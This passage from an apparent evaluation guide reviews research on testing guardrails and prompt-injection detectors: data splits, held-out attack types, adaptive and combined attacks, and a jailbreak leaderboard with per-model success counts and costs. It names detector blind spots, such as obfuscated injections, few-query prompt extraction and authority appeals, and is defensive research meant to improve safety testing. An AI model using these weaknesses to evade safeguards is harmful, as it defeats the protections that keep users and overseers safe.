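| Training examples | Recall on indirect harmful requests the model answers | False positives, harmless requests in original wording | False positives, harmless requests in indirect wording | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
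| None (original guardrail) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both at three levels | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| As above, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing old scores on harmless text | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

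The results in the second row are excellent only when the harmless requests keep their original wording. The guardrail had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. A test that didn't reword any harmless requests would have measured a false-positive rate of 0.7% and missed this problem. Harmless twins should therefore be reworded in the same way as the harmful requests.

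OR-Bench, in the last row, is a set of safe prompts that look suspicious. Developers use such prompts to reduce false alarms. Most OR-Bench prompts are indirect, so the guardrail learned to treat indirect requests as safe and caught almost none of the harmful ones. Judged only by its false-positive rates on harmless requests, 0.4% and 0.0%, the guardrail would have looked successful.

### Changing the language or format

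Some guardrails hardly react to rewording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guardrails. Across the six English styles, rewording changed each general-purpose model's verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. This is consistent with Karne's results, because Karne reworded the text that the guardrail had to judge, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's instruction and left the agent's action that the guardrail judged unchanged. The strongest guardrail, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts even without the instruction, so rewording the instruction could hardly have changed them.

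Translation had a larger effect than English rewording on every guardrail that reacted. Nemotron Nano, a 9-billion-parameter model, had a recall of only 54% in English and lost 7.4 points when the instruction was in Amharic. The effect was concentrated in a few instructions. When one request for a hotel recommendation was translated into Turkish, the share of actions that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. An average over all the instructions would hide this, so testers should look at the results for each original instruction.

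Agents can also write the same action in different formats. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a program to rewrite actions from JSON, a standard structured format, as typed computer commands. The program then converted each command back and confirmed that it matched the original exactly, so no one had to judge whether the meaning had changed. This is the best check available when the rewording can be done mechanically.

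The new format barely affected the most capable general-purpose models. But it raised the false-positive rate on AgentDojo by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of five guardrails built for agents. TS-Guard's rate went from 7.8% to 29%, and its recall rose by 6.6 points. A map that recorded only recall would have shown this as an improvement, even though the guardrail was blocking more than a quarter of the harmless actions taken by users' agents.

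## Testing on attack types the control has never seen

A paraphrase changes the wording of an attack but not the kind of attack, so a control that catches paraphrases may still miss a new kind. To test for this, a team needs a held-out type, which is an entire kind of attack or dataset that the developers keep out of training and use only for testing.

Almost all developers hold back some data for testing, and how they choose that data can determine whether a control scores perfectly or poorly.

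### Ways to split the data

The simplest method is to test on a random sample held out from training, but this can overstate what a control catches because attack collections are full of near-copies. Suppose the developers of a fraud filter write ten templates and fill in each one with 100 different bank names. If they train on a random 90% of these examples and test on the rest, about 90 versions of each template will be in the training set and about 10 in the test set, so the filter can get a perfect score by recognising the ten templates.

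Other splits keep larger groups of examples together:

| Split | What stays on one side | What a high score shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Each individual text | The control learned the patterns in this collection | Whether it catches anything outside the collection |
| By template | All texts made from one template or one original | It does not depend on those templates | Whether it catches other kinds of attack |
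| By attack type | All attacks of one kind | It catches a kind it was not trained on | Whether it catches kinds that are less like the training data |
| By source dataset | Everything from one collection | It does not depend on that collection's quirks | Whether the other collections contained the same attacks |

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, uses a form of the template split that keeps every paraphrase or disguised version of an example on the same side as the original. The developers also froze the splits and published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so nobody can quietly move difficult examples after seeing the results.

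Splitting a dataset differently cannot add variety that the data lacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks that all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. Any split of that set would test a control mainly on new endings, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

A team with several datasets can leave out each one in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, calls this leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is:

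LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here, f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be recall, accuracy or any other score. With five datasets, the team trains five classifiers and tests each on the dataset left out of its training. The same procedure works for attack types if each dataset contains one type. The team should publish every result, not just the average.

### A perfect score that fell to 75.5%

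In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) measured how much the choice of split matters. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combine a task, such as summarising, with a short document. The malicious ones include an instruction meant to hijack the model. Many of the harmless ones also include an instruction, such as a request to correct a due date, and some use words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "override". A classifier therefore couldn't do well just by looking for instructions or suspicious words.

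Akhi used the prompts to train DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that developers often turn into a classifier. With a random split into training and test prompts, it scored 100.0% in all three training runs, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

The other split kept three types of attack out of training: obfuscation, in which the attacker disguises the instruction, for example by encoding it; payload splitting, in which the model has to reassemble the instruction from pieces; and attacks in other languages. The test also used new documents and new attack sentences. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, averaged over three runs. That is only 9.5 percentage points better than labeling every prompt malicious, since 66.0% of the test prompts were.

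A repeat of the experiment, with an average accuracy of 75.3%, gives the results by type:

| Attack type | In training? | Test attacks | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | No | 300 | 18.2% |
| Payload splitting | No | 180 | 88.1% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% |
| Instruction inside the document | Yes | 190 | 100.0% |
| Instruction after the document | Yes | 133 | 100.0% |

The classifier caught every attack of the two familiar types, even though the documents and attack sentences were new. It also did fairly well on payload splitting without having seen an example. About nine in ten of its misses were obfuscated attacks, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on how many obfuscated attacks Akhi included.

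### What 24 examples taught the classifier

Akhi next added 24 attacks of the withheld types to the training data, 15 obfuscated and 9 split. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test subset containing the remaining attacks of those two types and all 418 harmless test prompts. Adding 48 or 120 attacks instead of 24 did not improve accuracy further. The amount of ordinary training data hardly mattered, since a classifier trained on a quarter of it scored 76.2% on the full test, about the same as one trained on all of it.

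This looks like a very cheap repair. One possible explanation is that the classifier had memorised the templates behind the 24 examples, so Akhi tested it on attacks with different introductory phrases, encodings and ways of splitting the text. It caught all of them. It had clearly learned something more general, and another test showed what. This one had 200 prompts in new encoded or split formats, half of them carrying harmless instructions:

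| Prompts | Correct before the 24 examples | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The classifier had mostly learned to treat encoded text as an attack, because its training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. Across all the encoded prompts, accuracy fell from about 58% to 53%, little better than chance. The earlier subset could not reveal the problem because none of its 418 harmless prompts used these formats. As with Karne's retrained guardrail, the mistake shows up only if the test includes harmless examples in the same form as the attacks.

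Akhi also ran the test with the withheld types on three published detectors, all built on the same DeBERTa model. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector was the most accurate, at 93.6%, and caught all 300 obfuscated attacks. But it missed about a fifth of the plain injections, all of which Akhi's own classifier caught. The detector from deepset caught every attack but flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

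Akhi kept the three attack types out of only one classifier's training, so the results for the published detectors aren't really held-out. ProtectAI may well have trained its detector on similar attacks. That detector's perfect score on obfuscation also seems to depend largely on the prompts being encoded rather than on their content, because it correctly allowed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts in the later test.

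Akhi's prompts came from 12 task templates and 48 documents, so the percentages are poor estimates for real attacks. Akhi's classifier caught 22.2% of 60 human-written injections from a public deepset dataset, and ProtectAI's caught 36.7%. The deepset detector caught 98.3%, but deepset had trained it on another part of the same dataset.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin looked for the same effect across 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary text such as emails. The classifiers used a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

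The main measure was AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it can't show how many attacks a control would block in use.

In ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on random parts of the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left out whole datasets, it was 0.912. This may look like a small drop, but it means that the share of pairs ranked the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22 times as many. Part of the drop could be an effect of pooling, because each left-out dataset gets its scores from a different classifier and the scores may not be on the same scale. The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem:

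| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the same source | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

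The two columns use different samples from each dataset, which could explain the small gaps for deepset and SafeGuard but is less likely to explain the larger ones.

The results in the table above are for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results for the same dataset could also differ widely between models. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, while the one for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

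Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, for example by treating anything that resembles an Enron email as safe. Fomin tested how easy the datasets were to tell apart by training a separate classifier to identify each prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

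That figure doesn't show how far the attack classifier relied on such clues. To find out, Fomin broke the activations down into features, patterns that ideally correspond to single concepts, and examined the 50 with the greatest weight in the classifier. Fourteen of them, or 28%, lost at least half their weight when Fomin removed one of the datasets from training. Eight of these barely separated attacks from harmless text and mainly reflected which dataset the text came from. The other six did separate them, but only when certain datasets were included. The 28% also depends on the definition used, since a stricter one gave 14% and a looser one 56%. Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the AUC, because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop.

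A dataset left out of training may still closely resemble one that was kept. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, accuracy on these harmful requests was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point. A tester should therefore check whether any remaining training dataset covers the same kind of attack before describing a result as evidence about an unseen type.

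On unfamiliar data, a control can also get worse mainly by raising more false alarms. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained several classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others. Their DeBERTa classifier's recall fell only from 96.3% to 91.0%, but its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were really malicious, fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. Much of the drop in precision occurred because only 3.5% of the unfamiliar test prompts were malicious, compared with 16% of the familiar ones. With the original proportion, precision would have been about 86%. The false-positive rate is more useful for a coverage map, and the figures imply that it rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. A much simpler classifier, based only on individual words, had a larger drop in recall, from 61.8% to 39.6%.

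In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested detectors on three test sets that they had kept out of both training and threshold tuning. Different detectors did best on different sets, so a team that tested on only one set could easily have chosen the wrong detector for the other two.

### Testing a guardrail without retraining it

Leaving out a dataset means training a new classifier each time. A company that buys a finished guardrail cannot do this, and often does not know what the developer trained it on. If the developer has published the training data, a tester can check whether it overlaps with the test prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared one released detector's training data with the benchmark that people had used to praise it. Otherwise, the tester has to find or write prompts that the developer is unlikely to have seen.

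*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B scored only 56.2% on the public prompts but dropped much less, to 49.7% on the new ones.

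These accuracy figures exaggerate some of the falls. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of more than 30 points with no change in its behaviour. Recall is a fairer comparison, and Young's totals are detailed enough to work it out to within a few points:

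| Guardrail | Accuracy, public → new | Recall, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | About 90% → 29% to 36% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | About 22% → 19% to 27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall reflects a real decline in performance, but Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. Llama Guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both.

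It is less clear why Qwen3Guard did so badly on the new prompts. The public prompts mostly state their harmful purpose openly, while Young wrote most of the new ones to hide it behind a business or research setting. That made them harder as well as newer, and the guardrail could have failed for either reason. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A real vendor might send the same message, so a guardrail could miss it however well it was trained.

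Two more sets of prompts would help show whether difficulty or training on the public prompts better explains the results. One would contain new requests as blunt as the public ones, and the other would put the public requests in business or research settings. If the guardrail caught the new blunt requests but missed the public ones in their new settings, difficulty would be the better explanation. Young suspects that some guardrails had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

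The new set is also small. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. But the 145 prompts cover nine categories, several with only ten prompts each, so one verdict can change a category's score by ten points. The 28 business prompts also share a single strategy. It would be fair to record on a map that Qwen3Guard missed most of Young's new prompts, but not that it catches about a third of new attacks in general.

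### When held-out families are too alike

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector called AdvGuard to stop people from extracting an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives to the model. They took four published families of attack, trained AdvGuard on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until each family had been the test. On average, it caught 99.98% of the attacks in the family it had not seen, with no false positives.

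AdvGuard relies heavily on comparing the queries in a session. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and analyses the clusters that form. An ordinary user tends to ask about different things, but someone trying to extract a system prompt often sends many variations of one question.

The four families produce these variations through paraphrasing, mathematical optimisation, a trained AI agent and random mutation, respectively. In all four, the attacker sends many similar queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard measures. The differences between the families therefore hardly affect detection, even though they matter to someone studying the attacks.

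AdvGuard's reliance on repetition isn't necessarily a weakness. If attackers have to repeat themselves, repetition is close to what NetSPI calls a base condition, and a detector that relies on it should catch new attack families too. But the test cannot establish that they must. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that a direct attack may succeed in one turn, and that very short sessions or highly varied queries may escape early detection. AdvGuard analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 queries. Until then, it relies on a classifier that judges each query separately. In tests on conversations, this classifier alone caught only 69% of the attack queries. A harder test would hold out attacks that need only a few queries, or whose queries have little in common.

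A category's name is a poor guide to whether its attacks differ from those the control has seen. Akhi withheld both payload splitting and obfuscation, and the classifier caught 88% of one and 18% of the other. How different the texts look is not a reliable guide either. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a program that could almost perfectly distinguish a standard set of injection prompts from each of three other groups of attacks, including a set of jailbreaks that the study's detectors handled well.

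A more useful approach is to identify the signal the control measures, then look for a version of the attack that doesn't produce it. For a filter that reads typed messages, this could be an instruction inside an image. For AdvGuard, it could be a leak from a single query. If the testers find such a version, they should hold it out and test the control on it. If they search seriously and find none, the team has a much better argument that its result will carry over to new attacks. The report should describe the search as well as the recall, because a reader who sees only "four held-out families" can't tell how different they were.

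### Confident misses

Many systems use a classifier's score as well as its verdict. For example, a company might block inputs with high scores, allow those with low scores and send the ones in between to a human reviewer. The reviewer can catch an unfamiliar attack only if the classifier gives it a middling score.

Biswas tested whether three published detectors did so: ProtectAI's version 2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack.

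The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors had most trouble with instructions in a document that change what the model does without containing anything harmful, such as telling it to answer in another language. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these. Biswas then measured how confident the detectors were about the attacks they missed, using a figure called severity:

S = the average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

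Here, p is the detector's estimated probability that the input is an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, regardless of how many attacks the detector missed.

The thresholds make this figure look more striking than it is. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack had a p below 0.028, and severity had to be at least 0.972. Biswas points this out, and reports that the missed attacks had an average p of about 0.001 to 0.007. Even so, if a company using one of these detectors had sent every input with a score between 0.2 and 0.8 to a reviewer, the reviewer would have seen none of the missed attacks. Nor were the missed attacks clearly weaker than the others. When Biswas tried the attacks on a 7-billion-parameter language model, 38% of the attacks ProtectAI's detector had missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it had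 caught, and the margins of error overlapped.

A standard check of a detector's confidence can miss failures on unseen attack types. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often attacks occur, so that about 10% of the inputs with a score of 0.1 are attacks. Calibration error measures the average mismatch. The larger Prompt Guard had a seemingly good calibration error of 0.062 on a mix of harmless documents and documents containing scams or misinformation, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so even a very large error on them barely affects the average. A team that relies on scores should therefore calculate the error on attacks separately.

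Changing the threshold sometimes helps. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model as a detector, and it missed 80.5% of the instructions that changed the model's behaviour without harmful content. But its AUC on them was 0.909, which means it usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. The three dedicated detectors had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.63 on the same attacks, not far from guessing. When Biswas reset their thresholds using harmless documents from the same source, they still missed at least 96%. All these documents came from one dataset, with the instruction always at the end, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. A team that finds a similar failure can calculate the AUC for that attack type before choosing a fix. A new threshold may be enough if the AUC is high, but if it is close to 0.5, the control needs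 different training data or a different design.

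## Testing against attackers who adapt and combine techniques

In a held-out test, the tester chooses the attacks, but real attackers choose their own and can keep trying until something works. Suppose the company improves its fraud filter until it blocks 95 of 100 varied test prompts. An attacker who discovers one of the five that get through can send it every time, so the filter's recall against that attacker is close to zero. Adding more prompts to the test would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would still be an average over attacks that the tester chose.

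Attackers also learn from how a control responds. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measured the effect of this on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, counting a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. AgentDojo's own fixed attack broke 10.4% of 949 scenarios when the agent ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, and 4.1% of 97 scenarios when it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5. The most successful adaptive attacker against each model broke 84.1% of scenarios with Qwen and 6.2% with Claude. The fixed attack made the two models look fairly similar, although Qwen was far easier to break.

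These rates depend on the number of attempts. Climbing the Hill, the trained model that reached 84.1%, broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, 84.1% within 41 and 87.4% within 100. The AutoPI tests also favoured the attacker, which knew the user's task and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. Damianakis and Psounis therefore don't present their rates as estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use.

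An adaptively developed attack becomes a fixed test once a tester saves it and reuses it elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them unchanged against the same model behind three added defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. These low rates are weak evidence of how well the defences would withstand adaptive attacks, because nobody had adapted the injections to them.

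### The weakest class may be one that nobody tested

Damianakis and Psounis express the problem with partial testing as an inequality. Let C be the set of all classes of attack, and let S be the classes that a team tests. For each class c, R_c is the share of scenarios in which the system survives an attacker who tries as hard as possible but uses only that class. Then:

min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over the classes in C

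The worst result over the tested classes, S, is never lower than the worst over all classes, C. Every class in S is also in C, so the minimum over C is taken over the same results and possibly others, and adding results can't raise a minimum.

Here is an invented example with three classes of prompt injection:

| Class | Scenarios survived | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that poses as a trusted source | 90% | Yes |
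| Text in a disguised form | 85% | Yes |
| Text that puts social pressure on the model | 40% | No |

The team reports a worst result of 85%, but the true worst is 40%. Running ten times as many tests of the first two classes would not correct the error. The reported and true figures are equal only if S, the set of tested classes, includes the weakest class, and the team can't know that it does without testing the others.

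If an attacker can switch between classes, the system survives a scenario only if it withstands all three. The classes defeat it in 10%, 15% and 60% of scenarios. At best, the two smaller groups of failures fall entirely within the largest, and the system survives 40% of scenarios. At worst, the three groups don't overlap, so failures add up to 85% and the system survives only 15%. The true figure lies somewhere between, and an attacker who combines classes in a single injection might push it lower still. The average of the three survival rates, 72%, is too high for either attacker.

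The inequality also assumes a best effort within each class, which is hard to achieve. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model survived in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search must have missed many successful attacks. A measured survival rate can therefore be too high even for a class the team tested.

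### High success rates from very few techniques

Testers have to try many kinds of attack to find the class where a control is weakest, but a search that aims only for a high success rate tends to try few. Technique coverage measures the attacks by counting how many different kinds have worked. High technique coverage therefore shows that the testing was broad, but also that many kinds of attack get past the control.

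He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, show how far apart the two measures can be. ASPIRE is a program, built mainly at Google, that looks for prompt-injection weaknesses in AI agents. One part explores new possibilities, and another exploits those that already look promising. The researchers counted each distinct combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place where the agent reads the planted text as one vulnerability. They then ran each part alone and both together:

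| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting has a higher success rate than exploring, but a team that chose it for that reason would have found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

He and colleagues also ran ASPIRE against agents with three published defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see which actions don't depend on it, and PI-Guard is a classifier for injections. The success rates are shares of tests on two benchmarks:

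| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities | Injection methods that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most, while MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against every defence, so no defence should be marked as covering any of the six. The number of working methods is a coarse measure, though, because the six methods are broad and one drops out only if every attack that uses it fails. A defence could make all six much less effective without changing that number.

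The difference between ASPIRE's success rates with and without a defence is also a poor measure of the defence's effect, because ASPIRE chooses its own tests and chooses differently when it faces a defence. In AgentDojo's office-work scenarios, its success rate rose from 35.4% to 47.7% after the researchers added Spotlighting. They suggest that Spotlighting's markers may have helped the model to read the planted text, or that clear refusals may have steered the search towards better attacks.

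The AutoPI tests had a similar trade-off. AutoPI uses PIAtlas, a taxonomy that the same two researchers developed, which sorts injections by how an attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In its full version, AutoPI has a language model write an injection for each sub-technique, then revise those that fail. It can also skip the taxonomy and keep revising one known attack. On Qwen3.6-35B, the results were:

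| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with at least one success, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, revising one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

In the success rate comparison, the paper's attacker used no more computing power than the two rival attackers. To compare coverage, the researchers ran the rivals for longer, which should have helped them.

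Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI, but more than 99% of its successes relied on an appeal to authority. Training a model only on those attacks could leave it exposed to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks based on just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

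The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 include too few successful attacks to support much of a ranking. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but it broke six scenarios and each rival broke four or five. Its reported 25% to 400% lead in class coverage comes from successes in five classes, compared with four, two and one for the rivals.

The lack of a success for three techniques on Qwen3.6-35B doesn't show that the model resists them. AutoPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it often never reached the techniques late in its list. ASPIRE's report separates confirmed vulnerabilities, partial successes, failed attempts and untried combinations, and He and colleagues don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security. A coverage map should use the same four categories and give the number of attempts beside each failure.

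### When one taxonomy both generates and scores the tests

AutoPI uses PIAtlas both to write its attacks and to count its successes, so its high coverage could partly reflect how it made the attacks. In a cruder version of this problem, a team asks a language model to write one test for each of 34 techniques, labels each test with the technique it asked for, and announces that its tests cover all 34. The team would get that score even if some tests did not use the requested technique and several were almost the same attack under different labels.

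AutoPI avoids the worst of this by counting a technique only when an attack succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled each successful injection from its text alone. They made three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 and normally counted a label if at least two calls returned it. In the 132 labelled scenarios that AutoPI broke on its first pass through the taxonomy, 73% of the successful injections showed the sub-technique AutoPI had asked for, and 78% showed the broader technique. If the researchers had labelled injections by the sub-technique requested, more than a quarter of those labels would have been wrong.

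The next check was to compare attackers with equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. The figures are average numbers of techniques, except in the first row:

| Comparison | AutoPI, full version | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all successes | 31 | 22 | 21 |
| AgentDojo, 98 successes each | 22.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
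| AgentDojo, 132 successes each, leaving out scenarios that the fixed attack broke | 26.0 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IPI Arena, 8 successes each | 8.8 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

On AgentDojo, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark with 41 scenarios, PIMiner led. Its attacks there combined about five techniques each and AutoPI's fewer than two, so eight of PIMiner's attacks could easily include more techniques than eight of AutoPI's. Whether that counts as greater variety depends on what the score is for. An attack labeled with five techniques shows that the combination works, but not that any of the five would work alone.

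The last check measured how far apart the attack texts were, without using the taxonomy. The researchers first removed the attackers' goals from the texts and converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning or style. Across all the successful attacks on AgentDojo, AutoPI's and PIMiner's texts were about equally spread out when one model did the conversion, and PIMiner's were more spread out when another did. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the fixed attack had broken, AutoPI's texts were more spread out with both models.

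Together, the checks suggest that AutoPI finds a wider range of attacks on AgentDojo, but by a smaller margin than 31 to 22 implies. They provide little support for the same claim on IPI Arena. They also can't reveal a technique that PIAtlas lacks, because the distance between texts measures only the variety of what the attackers found. A team that builds tests from a taxonomy can look for such gaps by having some testers work without seeing the taxonomy, then checking how many of their successful attacks are "unmapped".

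### Combinations of known techniques

A map with one row for each technique also doesn't show whether controls catch combinations of techniques. The 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three. Each AutoPI request specified only one sub-technique, although the typical template that Damianakis and Psounis had collected for their taxonomy combined three techniques.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested combinations on a much larger scale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same blocks.

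The test requests came from five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each area had 72 requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tested the survivors on 24 others and finally on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. The results from July 2026 were:

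| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert had not adjusted the combinations to any one model, but knew from experience which blocks tended to work. That experience made the expert's combinations 12 times as likely as random ones to succeed against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. Expert and random attacks did best in much the same areas, so a team could use a random search, which takes little effort, to find out where a control is weak, but the results would greatly understate how weak it is.

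Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend on finding one universal jailbreak by random search, after a correction for near-duplicate attacks:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

A simpler method, which divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, gives much lower figures. For Grok's cyber safeguards, FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, compared with $206 in the table. The statement also overstates the reach of an attack on Grok. It says that $58 was enough to develop one that worked "across every domain we tested", but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and neither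 the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. Readers should check claims about an attack's reach against the results for each area, just as they would check claims about a control.

The biology result also needs some caution, because automated graders decided whether each response was harmful enough to count. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders rarely counted a failed jailbreak as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that succeeded on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Some strong biological jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted, though the miss rate can't have been that high for every attack, because ten expert combinations passed in biology against an earlier model,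 Grok 4.3.

For the two models on which no universal jailbreak was found, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,200, if any exist. The 500 expert combinations also failed on these two models, which is further evidence that the models are strong, especially as so many of those combinations worked on the other two.

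However, FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. The researchers deliberately left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target because these cost too much to run across so many combinations, although they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. The results are therefore good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstand known techniques and many combinations of them, but they don't show whether either model would withstand an attacker who adapts.

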